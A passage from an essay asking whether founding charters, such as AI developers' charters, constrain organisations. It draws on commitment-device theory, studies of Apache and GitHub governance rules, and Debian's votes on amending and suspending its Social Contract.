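# Do founding charters constrain AI developers? Evidence from open-source project governance

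## What is a founding charter, and how can one tell whether it constrains anyone?

A founding charter is a public document in which an organisation states, at or near its start, the purposes and promises that should govern its later conduct. National constitutions are similar. Companies, charities and volunteer projects also write charters, and in the past decade some developers of artificial intelligence have too. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published its Charter in 2018, two years before it began selling access to its models. A pre-product charter is a founding charter published before the organisation sells or releases its main product. The organisation is promising how it will use money and power it does not yet have, so it gives up almost nothing by making the promise. Whether the charter constrains it depends on how much it would lose by dropping the promise later.

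AI developers' charters are few and recent, so they are hard to learn from. Open-source software projects have written founding documents since the 1980s, and they conduct many of their arguments in public, on mailing lists and in recorded votes. Some of those projects grew from hobbies into software that large companies depend on, so outsiders can read what happened to the founders' promises once money and power were at stake.

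### How an open-source project works

Programmers write software as source code, text that people can read and change. By default, copyright law forbids anyone but the owner from copying that text. An open-source licence gives everyone standing permission to use, copy, change and redistribute it, on certain conditions. Some licences require little more than credit. Others, called copyleft licences, require anyone who distributes a modified program to pass on the same freedoms, including access to the source code.

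Anyone can propose a change to the program, and people who do are called contributors. Maintainers, often a small group around the founder, decide which proposals enter the official version. They also control the name, the website and the releases. Unlike a company with a secret product, they have no right to stop others from copying the code. A group that dislikes their decisions can therefore start a fork, a copy of the code that it develops separately, usually under a new name and new leadership.

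Many larger projects have a foundation, a non-profit body that holds the trademark and the money and sometimes employs staff. Others belong to a company. In either case, unless they agree otherwise, contributors keep the copyright in what they wrote and license it to the project on the same terms as to everyone else. If the owner of a copyleft program later wants to relicense it, meaning to offer new versions under different terms, the owner must get permission from every contributor or rewrite their code. A contributor licence agreement can remove this obstacle. It is a contract that gives the project's owner broad rights over contributed code, often including the right to relicense it. Relicensing does not change the terms of copies already in circulation.

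### Four kinds of founding text

People use words like "charter", "manifesto" and "constitution" loosely, for documents that differ in how much use they are in a dispute. A statement of purpose explains why the organisation exists, and is usually too general for anyone to prove a violation. A promise to outsiders is more definite, since users can compare it with what the organisation does, but they often can't enforce it. Rules of procedure settle who decides and how, including who may change the other documents. A court can enforce a licence, but the licence binds the people who receive the code. An owner who holds all the copyright can release the next version on other terms, even if a copyleft condition strictly limits everyone else.

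The best-known early example mixes the first two kinds. Richard Stallman had left the Artificial Intelligence Lab at MIT to write GNU, a free replacement for the Unix operating system. In *The GNU Manifesto*, Stallman (1985) asked for money, machines and labour, and listed what he had so far: a text editor, a debugger, around 35 utilities, a compiler that he hoped to release that year, and a kernel (the core of an operating system) that still lacked many features. The manifesto was pre-product, because nobody could yet run a GNU system. Most of the text argues that software should be free, but it also promises that everyone could modify and redistribute GNU, and that no distributor could restrict its further redistribution. The manifesto could not enforce this promise. The GNU General Public License, a copyleft licence whose first version dates from 1989, made it a condition that a copyright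 holder could enforce in court.

Debian, another free operating system, adopted its founding promises, the Debian Social Contract, in 1997. The project was four years old and already had releases and users, so the contract is less of an example of a charter written before the product than its reputation suggests. Debian's developers knew a good deal about what they were promising, unlike Stallman in 1985 or OpenAI in 2018.

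### The theory of commitment devices

A founding charter looks like an attempt at what social scientists call a commitment device, in which someone makes a later choice impossible for themselves, or attaches a penalty to it, so that others can rely on their promise. Homer's Ulysses did something similar when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering onto their rocks. Whether a charter succeeds depends on whether anything prevents or penalizes breaking it.

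The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the logic in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which later became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Announcing that he will go no higher achieves little, because the seller knows he would. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him. Once the seller has seen the bet, she can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

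Schelling then pointed out that the seller can get around this scheme by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The buyer's commitment then depends on the price of the release, not on the $5,000 penalty. Schelling added that betting with many people might prevent this, because negotiating with all of them could be too difficult. Similarly, if a copyleft program has hundreds of contributors and no contributor licence agreement, an owner who wants different terms has to find and persuade hundreds of people. With such an agreement, the owner gets all those releases in advance.

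Several of Schelling's other remarks apply almost directly to charters. A person can pledge their reputation, but only if the public can see both the promise and the outcome. Visible loopholes weaken a commitment from the start. Someone who wants to back down will look for a "rationalized reinterpretation of the original commitment" to disguise the retreat. Nobody can check whether a country has kept an agreement to stimulate exports "as much as possible", so the parties may have to tie the bargain to an observable and slightly arbitrary measure instead. The "right" to be sued, which textbooks list among the privileges of a corporation, is useful to the corporation because nobody would lend to a borrower they could not sue.

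Promises can be enforced without courts. The economist Oliver Williamson thought that people overrated courts, since long contracts are always incomplete and judges know little about the business. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, studied what firms do instead, especially the commercial equivalent of handing over a hostage. A franchiser, for instance, may require the franchisee to rent the outlet's site from it on a short lease. If the franchisee lets quality slip, the franchiser can end the lease, and the franchisee loses what he has invested in the premises. This deters cheating as long as he would lose more than he could gain by cheating.

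Williamson noted that a hostage can hold people to a bargain after they make it, and can also screen them beforehand, because someone who plans to cheat will be reluctant to hand one over. The screening makes it harder to tell from kept promises whether the hostage constrained anyone. If only sincere people give hostages, they will keep their word more often than others even where the hostage doesn't affect what anyone does.

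Economists have also studied commitments that people make against their own weakness. The working paper *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) separates hard commitments, which carry real economic penalties, from soft ones, which carry only psychological costs. It leaves out commitments meant to influence others, and a charter is at least partly of that kind, since its writers want donors, recruits and the public to trust them. The paper's central example is still useful. Rachel is about to run ten miles and signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. If B is the benefit of running and C is its cost, both as she will judge them when she is tired and on the road, then without the contract she runs only if B > C. With it, she runs if B + 1,000 > C.

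The contract therefore changes what Rachel does only when C − B is between zero and $1,000. If she already prefers running to walking, she runs with or without the contract. If C − B is more than $1,000, she walks and pays the penalty. Someone who sees her running cannot tell whether she is doing it because of the contract.

Unlike Rachel, an organisation is more than one person. In a 1979 book, the political theorist Jon Elster treated some political institutions as self-binding, but he later changed his mind. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he credited the change to the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster found the remark too stark but nearer the truth than his old view. Even Ulysses constrained others as well as himself, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

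Elster set out the reasons at more length in *Ulises revisitado*, an article published in Spanish. He recalled that the French assembly of 1791 forbade the king to bring troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. The king had no say in that rule, so the assembly was binding him rather than itself. Similarly, a majority of 51 per cent that expects to shrink binds its opponents and successors if it writes its preference into the constitution so that undoing it will take 67 per cent. Elster did think self-binding was possible, and his example was Hungary's decision of 1989–90 to create a constitutional court with power over parliament. But he also observed that an individual can ask an outside institution to enforce a commitment, while a society mostly has nothing outside itself to do so. In India, for example, parliament regularly responded to the supreme court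 striking down laws by amending the constitution.

The founders of a software project or company can bind themselves slightly better than a nation can, because courts, licences and rival organisations exist outside them. Even so, much of the apparent self-restraint in a charter is an attempt by the founders to restrain their successors.

In *Parchment and Politics*, the legal scholar Daryl Levinson (2011) asked why powerful people obey rules that they could override or reinterpret. The worry goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound", and James Madison feared that written rights would be mere "parchment barriers". The usual answer is that courts enforce the rules, but Levinson replied that one must then explain why people with money and guns listen to judges. An organisation that points to its board, trustees or voting rules as guardians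 of its charter faces the same problem, because someone can usually replace the board. On Levinson's reading of Madison, such guardians protect a rule only if their own interests align with the rule and their institutional position is hard for its opponents to change.

Levinson explained obedience mostly by people's interests. Josh Chafetz, another law professor, answered that some of it comes from a felt moral obligation to abide by the community's decisions. He may well be right about open-source projects, where many of the people involved are volunteers who joined because of the promises. Any account of what makes a charter hard to escape should therefore include shame and conscience as well as lawsuits.

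### The cheapest escape

These arguments add up to a simple model. Call G the gain that the people in charge would get by acting against the promise. They have five ways out. They can amend the text by its own procedure, suspend it, reinterpret it, supersede it with a newer document, or breach it. Each has a cost to them, in money, delay, lost colleagues, damaged reputation or bad conscience. The promise holds only while

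G < min(cost of amending, suspending, reinterpreting, superseding, breaching).

Schelling's example of a house buyer shows why the smallest of the costs matters most. The buyer faced a $5,000 penalty, but the seller found a way around it.

All numbers in this example are invented. Volunteers run a mapping program, and their charter promises that every part of it will stay free for anyone to copy and change. A car maker offers them $10 million for a new route-planning component if they keep its code closed. The figures below represent, in millions of dollars, everything the project's leaders would lose by each way of getting out of the charter's promise.

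| Way out | Original rules | Amendment made ten times as costly | The same, and an outside panel interprets the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend | 40 | 400 | 400 |
| Suspend | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Reinterpret | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| Supersede | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Breach | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Cheapest way out | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Does the promise hold against an offer of 10? | No | No | Yes |

Under the original rules, the leaders announce that the component is an "add-on" and so was never "part of the program". The complaints cost them $2 million, but they still come out $8 million ahead. If the members had made the charter ten times as costly to amend, the leaders would do the same thing, because they never planned to amend it. The promise holds only if an outside panel interprets the charter, and even then only narrowly. If the car maker raises its offer to $14 million, the leaders can publish a new "strategy"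 that replaces the charter.

Nobody can measure these costs precisely, so the model is more useful for raising questions than for calculating answers. It highlights two points that a reader of charters might miss. First, the gains and costs that matter are those of the people who decide. If a foundation pays for the lawsuit while its directors collect the reward, the lawsuit may not deter them at all. Second, G changes over time. It is close to zero in a project with no product and no money, and success can multiply it a thousandfold, but the cost of escape will not necessarily grow at the same rate.

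Founders should not make a charter as hard to change as possible, because they cannot foresee what their successors will face. Williamson quoted a thirty-two-year coal supply contract in which the two companies said they expected omissions and surprises. They agreed to renegotiate whenever the terms became inequitable, and to treat a gap of more than ten per cent from the market price as proof of hardship. Elster cited Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped to draft the French constitution of 1848 and thought it safer to make orderly change easy than to provoke people by binding them too tightly. A charter that its members can amend openly may serve them better than a rigid one that their leaders quietly reinterpret.

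### Testing for constraint

Saying that a charter constrained an organisation is a causal claim, and it requires three conditions. First, the people in charge must have stood to gain something they wanted from a particular action. Second, the charter must have forbidden that action, on a reading that people would have accepted before the temptation arose. Third, the people in charge must have acted differently from how they would have acted without the charter.

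The third requirement is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened without the charter. Other evidence can partly substitute. A vote may show that a majority favoured a change that failed because the rules required more than a simple majority. Letters or court exhibits may show that leaders wanted to do something and were told that the charter prevented it. A similar organisation without the promise may have received the same offer and accepted it.

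When a promise does meet a temptation that it forbids, one of six things happens.

- Kept at a cost: the organisation gives up something it wanted and does what it promised.
- Amended by its own procedure: the people entitled to change the text do so, in the way the rules prescribe.
- Suspended: the text stays as it is, but the organisation sets it aside for a time or for a particular case.
- Reinterpreted: the words stay the same and the organisation adopts a reading that permits what the earlier reading excluded.
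- Superseded: a newer document takes over the role of the old one, whether or not anyone formally repeals it.
- Breached: the organisation acts against the promise while the promise is still in force.

A single episode can involve more than one of these, and some are more discreditable than others. An amendment after open debate may be a good use of the rules. It can also show that the original text had some force, even though it was changed, if the organisation had to wait for a vote or settle for less than it wanted. Reinterpretation is the hardest to identify because it looks so much like honest clarification. Stallman wrote in 1985 that he would give GNU away free to everyone, and later added a footnote calling the wording careless. He explained that he had meant nobody would have to pay for permission to use the system, not that every copy should be free of charge. The 1985 text already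 described businesses that would copy and mail GNU for a fee, so the footnote permitted nothing that a careful reader would have thought excluded, even though it could pass for a convenient second thought.

Many promises are never tested by temptation, so an outsider can't tell whether they constrain anyone. In the model, if an organisation kept a promise when it stood to gain $1 million by escaping it, the cheapest escape cost more than $1 million. If it escaped, the cheapest escape cost no more than that. If nobody ever stood to gain from escaping, the cheapest escape might cost a billion dollars or nothing. A very strong promise may go untested because it is strong, since nobody bothers to make an offer they know the organisation must refuse. From the outside, it looks the same as a promise that nobody has had a reason to break.

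A long record of agreement between a charter and its founders' conduct can also mislead, because founders tend to write down what they already intend to do. Treaties raise the same problem, since governments prefer to sign the ones they would comply with anyway. By the time Stallman published his manifesto, he had already refused to sign nondisclosure agreements and had resigned from his job so that MIT would have no legal excuse to stop him giving GNU away. If he then kept GNU free for as long as he ran it, his convictions explain both the document and the behaviour, and removing the document would probably have changed little. A charter faces a harder test when people who neither wrote it nor share its founders' convictions take charge of something valuable.

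## Do open-source projects run the way their written rules say?

The best large-scale evidence comes from the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports hundreds of open-source programs. A project that wants to join first goes through the Apache Incubator, where it works under rules its own developers did not write. At the end, Apache either "graduates" the project, accepting it for continued support, or "retires" it. To graduate, a project needs at least two releases, compliance with Apache's licence, and core developers from at least three organisations. Apache also tells projects to conduct their business on archived public mailing lists, so outsiders can read much of what people did under the rules.

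Chakraborti, Atkisson and colleagues (2024), in *Do We Run How We Say We Run?*, compared the Incubator's rules with the emails of 208 projects. They took 234 policies from Apache's manuals and guides, many of which contained several instructions, and used language software to split them into 422 rules with one action each. They split 723,863 developer emails in the same way, which produced about two million English statements about what people were doing or proposing. Other software then grouped similar statements into topics. Forty-two topics, such as releases, voting and licensing, contained both Apache rules and routine email discussion. The final comparison covered 316 rules and 475,546 statements.

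The other 106 rules, a quarter of the total, matched no sizeable group of emails. In an earlier version of the study, Chakraborti, Atkisson and colleagues (2023) remarked that policy documents often contain dated material that is remote from daily work. Some of the 106 may well have no effect in practice. But a rule that everyone obeys can also go unmentioned, since people seldom write to a mailing list to say that they are complying with a prohibition. If a founding prohibition is missing from this kind of data, we therefore can't tell whether it was ineffective or fully obeyed.

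### How the researchers measured "internalization"

Chakraborti and colleagues first asked whether developers were more active on topics with more rules. The correlation was weak (r = 0.23, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one; p = 0.13). They concluded that activity and the number of rules were unrelated, which is slightly too strong because, with only 42 topics, the data are also compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.5.

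They then asked whether developers' words resembled the rules, which they called internalization. For each email statement, a language model compared it with every rule in the same topic and rated how similar the two were in meaning, from 0 to 1. The researchers kept only the highest rating:

internalization of a statement = max(similarity to rule 1, similarity to rule 2, …, similarity to rule n).

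The researchers averaged these scores for each topic. Topics with more rules tended to have higher averages (r = 0.744, p < 0.001). The pattern held when the researchers removed 34 policies about graduation, retirement and what follows them, which left correlations of 0.18 with activity and 0.69 with internalization.

Part of the strong correlation may be an artefact of using the highest similarity score, because a statement in a topic with many rules has more chances to resemble one of them. If similarity scores were random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average highest score for a topic with n rules would be n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one rule and 0.9 for nine. Real scores are not random, and rules on the same topic resemble each other, so the effect should be smaller, but it would still push the correlation upwards even if developers had never read the rules.

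A more serious problem for judging whether projects keep their promises is that similar wording does not show that a project followed its rules. These examples come from Chakraborti and colleagues' published scores. The last column is a judgement about the content of each email.

| Apache rule | What a developer wrote | Score | Does it fit the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A project's management committee is responsible for overseeing it | The rule itself, word for word | 0.99 | Someone repeated it, which shows little about oversight |
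| Releases that meet all of Apache's requirements are a condition for graduation | The project needs to graduate before it is ready for its next release | 0.47 | Apparently not |
| A majority vote lasts at least 72 hours | The vote will run for at least 120 hours | 0.39 | Yes |
| New projects report monthly for three months, then quarterly | The project missed a report for one month | 0.27 | No |

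The developer who wanted to graduate before releasing scored higher than the one who announced a valid vote. Chakraborti and colleagues considered software that would judge whether a statement agrees with a rule or contradicts it, but rejected it as too crude for informal conversation. That was reasonable for their purpose, because they wanted to know how far developers think about their work in Apache's terms. But the scores can't establish their other conclusion, that developers "respect" policies that Apache specifies at length.

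Any good measure of whether projects follow their rules would have to distinguish firm rules from customs. Training material from the Apache Incubator warns against turning good practice into rules, and describes much of Apache's approach as judgement rather than procedure. It treats 72 hours as a common convention for informal approval, where a proposal passes if nobody objects. The guidance for formal votes is stronger, but it still says only that they should "generally" last that long.

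### Which projects graduated

Chakraborti and colleagues also tested whether projects that followed the rules more closely were more likely to graduate from the Incubator. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor is associated with the odds of graduating when the other factors stay the same. They began with 89 possible factors: five measures of a project's size, output and time in the Incubator, plus its activity and its internalization on each of the 42 topics. Statistical selection reduced these to 11.

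Neither activity nor internalization predicted graduation for the five topics with the most rules, but at least one of them did for some topics with fewer rules. A project that scored one standard deviation above average on internalizing the rules about voting periods had about 2.5 times the odds of graduating. A project that scored one standard deviation above average on activity related to patches (proposed corrections to the code) had about 2.7 times the odds.

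Projects that discussed their reports to the Incubator more often were more likely to fail. An increase of one standard deviation in such discussion was associated with odds of success about one-sixth as high. Chakraborti and colleagues doubted that reporting itself causes much of the harm. Projects usually discuss reports only when they are due, but Apache asks struggling projects to report more often, so trouble probably causes both the reporting and the retirement. The researchers did mention Apache Gossip, a small project that found the reports a burden and eventually retired.

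Other results probably also reflect the outcome's effect on what projects discuss. Projects that are about to graduate talk about graduation requirements, and the rule on project wikis applies only once the Incubator has voted to retire a project. When the researchers removed the end-of-incubation policies, only voting periods, patches and reporting remained significant. The voting result is the most interesting of these because a hurried majority might want to skip a formal vote. But good organisation may explain it, since well-organised teams probably hold proper votes and also produce the releases that Apache wants to see.

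An earlier study found a somewhat larger role for written rules. Yin and Chakraborti (2022) extracted rules and norms from the communications of 253 Incubator projects, and according to Chakraborti and colleagues, the more successful projects made more use of definite rules. The two findings are compatible if it helps a project to have some settled way of working, whether or not it is the one Apache has written about most. Graduation doesn't show, in either study, whether anyone kept a promise that had become hard to keep.

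### Permissions outnumber prohibitions

The Incubator's rules come from a foundation. Many projects also write their own, often in a file called GOVERNANCE.md stored with their code on GitHub, the most widely used host for open-source projects. GitHub keeps every earlier version of the file, so researchers can see what changed and when.

In *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source*, Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared the earliest and latest versions of these files in 637 projects, with data up to 2022. They used software to identify who acts in each sentence, what they do, and whether the wording permits, recommends, requires or forbids it. For example, in "The technical committee must ratify the development roadmap", the committee is the role, ratifying is the action, and "must" makes it an obligation.

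The average number of types of role in the files rose from 3.46 to 3.95, and of types of action from 3.86 to 4.46. More than half of each increase disappeared when the researchers compared samples of equal length, so longer documents explain much of it. A companion paper by Noori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *A Human Behavioral Baseline for Collective Governance in Software Projects*, reports the same changes in 710 projects, but it is not independent confirmation because those projects include the 637. It also reports that projects added 82,076 lines and deleted 25,793 over all the recorded revisions.

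By the time the data ended, only 279 of the 637 projects had revised their written rules after the day of the first version. The others may have had rules that were very hard to amend, or someone may have written the file quickly and forgotten about it.

The governance files that Noori and colleagues studied contain very few explicit prohibitions. They divided the files' normative wording into enabling terms, such as "can" and "may", and restricting terms, such as "cannot" and "must not". In both the earliest and the latest versions, over 97 per cent of this wording was enabling, with about 40 permissions for every prohibition. The files may still impose many obligations, because this figure leaves out duties, which the study analysed separately by comparing "must" and "will" with "should" and with "can" and "may". Noori and colleagues attributed the scarcity of prohibitions partly to contributors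 being volunteers, who can leave if they dislike the rules.

Counting verbs is a rough way to look for constraint, though, because a permission can limit a founder if it gives real power to other people. Suppose one project's rule is that members may remove the leader by majority vote, and another's is that the leader must not ignore the members. The software would classify the first as enabling and the second as restricting, but the first would restrain a leader far more.

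The same paper's less prominent figures on specific roles are more informative. Rules about the project's leader made up 2.2 per cent of the roles in the average early version and 1.7 per cent in the latest, a difference that could be due to chance. Rules about ordinary participants and maintainers took up far more of the text. The share for oversight committees rose only from 1.6 to 2.7 per cent. Some limits on leaders may appear under other headings, such as steering committees, but the files evidently contain little about the person with the most power.

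Penalties are rarer still. Fewer than one in a thousand actions fell into Noori and colleagues' category for exchanges of value, such as paying, compensating or penalising someone. The files contain almost nothing like the forfeit that Schelling's house buyer would owe if he broke his promise. Projects may still rely on penalties that nobody has to write down, such as lost contributors and a damaged reputation.

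The classification of actions was partly manual. In a reliability check, two researchers agreed on 82 per cent of a sample of 50 actions, but the paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. Kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance, so in its standard form it can't exceed the raw agreement, and one of the two numbers is presumably wrong. Even so, exchanges of value are so rare in the data that a fair amount of misclassification would not make them common.

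GOVERNANCE.md files also contain only some of the rules that govern a project. Noori and colleagues acknowledged that many important rules are in contribution guides or the settings of automated tools, or are not written down at all. Licences and founding promises are often in separate documents too, so a survey of GOVERNANCE.md files could easily miss a text like the Debian Social Contract.

### Working rules first, authority later

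Qiu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *From Collaboration to Regulation*, examined fewer projects but read the documents themselves instead of relying on software. They chose PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, widely used toolkits for building neural networks that originated at Facebook, Google and Baidu respectively. They gathered 109 documents, including contribution guides, codes of conduct, templates and blog posts, and traced 1,754 recorded edits to them up to the end of 2024. Most edits corrected wording, moved text or updated technical details. Discarding those and combining duplicates left 265 substantive changes.

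The projects generally wrote rules about daily work first. Within about two years of starting, they were explaining how to submit code, where to ask questions and what reviewers would accept. Rules about who holds authority and how people gain it tended to appear later and change less. The researchers also sorted the 265 changes by what each one did.

| Function of the change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
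| Refining an existing workflow | 120 | 45.3% |
| Developing the community and its formal roles | 53 | 20.0% |
| Adopting norms common across open source | 50 | 18.9% |
| Coordinating different groups, channels or stages of decision | 42 | 15.8% |

PyTorch's rules for reviewing code are a typical case of refining a workflow. At first, its guide told contributors to keep revising a proposal until the team accepted it. The project later added that reviewers who had asked for changes should look again within 24 hours of the author making them, because the author could not proceed until then. Such rules do restrain people with power, since reviewers now have a deadline even when they would rather do something else. But only a day's delay is at stake, and the guide sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

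Qiu and colleagues noticed that written rules sometimes lag behind practice. When PyTorch added its governance document in 2019, the text described maintainers, core developers and moderators in the present tense and named the people who held those positions, so it seems to have recorded an existing arrangement. TensorFlow's criteria for reviewing designs similarly drew on reviews the team had been conducting "for a while".

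PyTorch published its governance document after releasing version 1.0 in 2018, when it already had a product, users and an established leadership. This is nearly the reverse of publishing a charter before having a product. PyTorch's few later changes to rules about roles clustered around major events, such as its 2022 move to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The pattern suggests that changes in who held power led to changes in the written rules, although three corporate-backed projects are too few to generalize from.

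### Why routine records miss temptation

These studies support fairly confident conclusions about ordinary governance texts. Most of them allocate tasks and powers, explain procedures and grow as projects add to them. They contain little that would stop a determined leader from doing something profitable unless they give other people the means to object. Developers absorb some of the language, and projects where they do so on certain procedural matters, such as holding votes for the prescribed time, tend to be more successful.

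This evidence does not show whether a founding promise holds when a project's leaders would gain by breaking it. The datasets do not record what leaders stood to gain by breaking a rule, or what they would have done without it. A leader could follow the rules on thousands of routine matters and abandon the central promise once, when a buyer appeared, and the average would barely change.

The Apache method would probably miss such an event. The software searched for recurring activities and discarded about a third of all statements because they did not fit any routine, and a fight over whether to give up a founding principle is far from routine. Some of the fight might also take place on private mailing lists, which Chakraborti and colleagues could not read. Evidence about temptation has to come from individual disputes in which people record their preferences, as Debian's developers have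 done in formal votes on their founding promises.

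## What happens when members vote to change a founding promise?

Debian's voting members are its developers, about a thousand volunteers who build the operating system. Any developer with a few sponsors can propose a general resolution, a binding vote of all developers. They have used these votes to change the Debian Social Contract twice, in 2004 and 2022, and in August 2026 they refused to add a new promise to it.

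### The five promises

The *Debian Social Contract, Version 1.0* (1997) has five clauses. In the first, headed "Debian Will Remain 100% Free Software", the developers promised to keep the whole system free and never make it depend on a non-free program. They also promised to share their improvements, keep their bug report database public, and put the interests of users and the free software community first.

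In the fifth clause, Debian's developers acknowledged that some users need programs that are not free, and they set aside separate areas of the download archive for such software. Debian hosts these programs, but they are not officially part of the Debian system, which is in an area called "main". Developers decide what may go in main using the Debian Free Software Guidelines, a list of tests published with the contract. For example, a licence must let people modify the program and pass it on, and must not rule out any kind of use, such as use in a business.

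These promises can conflict. Suppose a laptop's Wi-Fi works only with a file that the manufacturer forbids anyone to modify. If Debian leaves the file out, it keeps the first promise but fails a user whose interests it has also promised to prioritize. The fifth clause eases the conflict by letting Debian offer the file without making it part of the system. This works only as long as people accept the distinction between the Debian system and the other software Debian hosts.

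### The 3:1 rule

For its first six years, the contract had no special protection. Under Debian's constitution of June 2003, developers needed a 3:1 majority to amend the constitution but not the contract. Someone had proposed closing this gap in a draft amendment from 2000, arguing that developers read the existing clause in wildly different ways and that the project's core documents deserved the same protection against hasty changes as the constitution. Developers adopted the idea in the constitution of October 2003. The people who wrote the promises in 1997 had therefore done little to bind anyone. Later members bound both themselves and their successors by making the contract hard to change, much as Elster would have expected.

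Under the current *Debian Constitution* (2022), each voter ranks the options on the ballot, including a default option called "None of the above". The secretary then counts the votes in three steps:

1. Quorum: an option survives only if enough voters rank it above the default. The number required is three times half the square root of the number of developers.
2. Majority: an option that changes a founding document needs at least three voters who rank it above the default for each voter who ranks it below. Other options need only more supporters than opponents.
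3. Contest: the surviving options compete in pairs, by simple majority, and an option that beats all the others wins. Further rules deal with ties and cycles.

In April 2004 Debian had 911 developers. The quorum was 1.5 times the square root of that number, or about 45.3, so an option needed 46 supporters. A change to the contract with 46 supporters would pass if no more than 15 people opposed it. About five per cent of the members could therefore rewrite the founding promises if nearly everyone else stayed away. Under this formula, the quorum also falls as a share of the membership as a project grows. With 10,000 developers, it would be 150 votes, or 1.5 per cent.

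The rule thus requires a large majority but only a low turnout. It tests each change only against the default, not against other changes on the same ballot, so once two amendments have both passed the 3:1 test, a one-vote margin can decide between them.

### The "editorial" change of 2004

Early in 2004 some developers proposed to stop supporting the non-free area and repeal the fifth clause. Their resolution would have made the contract stricter, but it also needed a 3:1 majority, because the rule requires the same majority to tighten a founding promise as to loosen it. The fifth clause is still in the contract.

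Andrew Suffield then proposed a new text for the whole contract, titled "Editorial amendments to the social contract". Its first clause changed "100% Free Software" to "100% free" and promised that "the Debian system and all its components" would be free. Debian's *General Resolution* (2004) records that the change passed in April by 174 votes to 39, a ratio of 4.46 to 1. Only 214 of the 911 developers voted, and 19 more votes against the change would have blocked it.

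Within hours, the release manager, Anthony Towns, announced a consequence that many voters had not expected. Towns decided when the next version of Debian, code-named Sarge, was ready, and he had previously exempted documentation and firmware (the low-level code that a device such as a network card needs to work) from the guidelines. In *Social Contract GR's Affect on sarge* (2004), a message to the developers, he wrote that he could no longer justify the exemptions because the first clause was no longer limited to software. Without them, important packages would lose their documentation, many pieces of hardware would stop working with Debian, and someone would have to rewrite the installer. He did not expect the changes to be finished within the year.

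In a passage from January that Towns quoted, Suffield had openly explained that he removed every reference to "software" because people disagreed about what it meant. This only clarified the promise if the word had always covered everything in digital form, but extended it to manuals and much else if the word meant programs. Hamish Moffatt (2004), who was "stunned" that the resolution had passed, replied that editorial changes usually clarify a text without changing its meaning. Another developer answered that people had voted on the resolution's contents, not its title.

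Developers also argued about whether so few people should have been able to change the contract. That year's election for project leader had drawn 482 voters, more than twice as many as the vote on the contract. Towns replied that a recent and plainly substantive change to the constitution had attracted only 160. When Moffatt complained that 46 developers could alter the contract, Suffield objected that everyone else would also have to be absent or apathetic. Moffatt thought that would be easy to arrange by making a proposal look dull and technical, in a language foreign to many of the developers. They also disagreed about whether anyone had objected in time. The project secretary, Manoj Srivastava, had seen no dissent on the wording, but Andreas Barth pointed to messages from March that contained both dissent and a proposed amendment.

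Debian's founder, Ian Murdock, said in *Sarge in Debian Toybox Until 2005?* that Debian had a huge commercial opportunity and could not wait until the following year to release Sarge. He had a financial interest in the matter, since he chaired a company that sold support for Debian. Bruce Perens, who had drafted the 1997 contract, did not expect such a delay and suggested that Debian could release Sarge under the old rules.

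Towns would not do that on his own authority. He invited the technical committee, which settles disputes between developers, to overrule him. One developer replied that the committee could no more override a founding document than Towns could, and suggested a "Sarge Exception" for a single release. When someone proposed releasing Sarge regardless of what was in it, Towns asked why Debian should bother to have a social contract if it was going to violate it deliberately. The person he was writing to preferred to call the exception a "rider" on the contract.

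The developers voted again in July, and 396 took part. *Results for Sarge Release Schedule in view of GR 2004-003* (Srivastava, 2004) gives the following counts against the default, then called "Further discussion".

| Option | For | Against | Majority needed | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone the changes until Sarge is out | 339 | 45 | 3:1 | Yes, and won |
| Postpone them until September 2004 | 293 | 78 | 3:1 | Yes |
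| Add an apology to the contract | 270 | 93 | 3:1 | No |
| Adopt a "transition guide" as a new founding document | 258 | 106 | 3:1 | No |
| Return to the old wording | 255 | 110 | 3:1 | No |
| Reaffirm the new wording | 155 | 188 | 1:1 | No |

Of the six outcomes, the April vote was an amendment by the promise's own procedure, and the July vote was a suspension. The suspension would end, and the new text would apply, after the release of Sarge, which came out in June 2005.

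The July figures also show an awkward effect of supermajority rules such as the 3:1 requirement, which protect whichever text was adopted last, whether or not the founders wrote it. Seventy per cent of those who expressed a preference would have accepted a return to the 1997 wording, and there was no majority for reaffirming the new one, but 110 developers were enough to block the return. A change that 174 people had made in April, under a title that some found misleading, now had the same protection as a founding promise.

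In this case, though, the rule probably didn't affect the result. Postponement beat a return to the old wording by 257 to 122 in a direct comparison, so it would have won even if every option had needed only a simple majority. Some members who declined to reaffirm the new text may have supported it but wanted to release Sarge first.

In the comments beneath Köthe (2004), *Debian postpones social contract changes*, a developer who maintained around 240 packages thought postponement betrayed the promise, because Debian would now be knowingly distributing non-free material in main. Another commenter pointed out that the previous release, which users would have had to keep if Sarge were held back, contained at least as much of it. This weakens the complaint considerably, since holding Sarge back would have spared Debian from knowingly releasing non-free material but would not have given anyone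 a freer system in the meantime.

### Firmware on the installer, 2022

Developers voted on firmware again in 2006 and 2008. By 2022 the argument was about the installer, the image that new users download to set up Debian. In a blog post that spring, the developer Steve McIntyre explained that the official installers included a small set of free firmware but could not include any from the non-free area, because that area was officially not part of Debian. He said this had been a deliberate policy for many years.

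McIntyre's description of the policy is good evidence of constraint because he wanted to change it and stood to gain from a looser reading, yet accepted that the stricter one was in force. Debian kept this part of its promise until 2022, even though this meant that for years its installers did not support a lot of common hardware.

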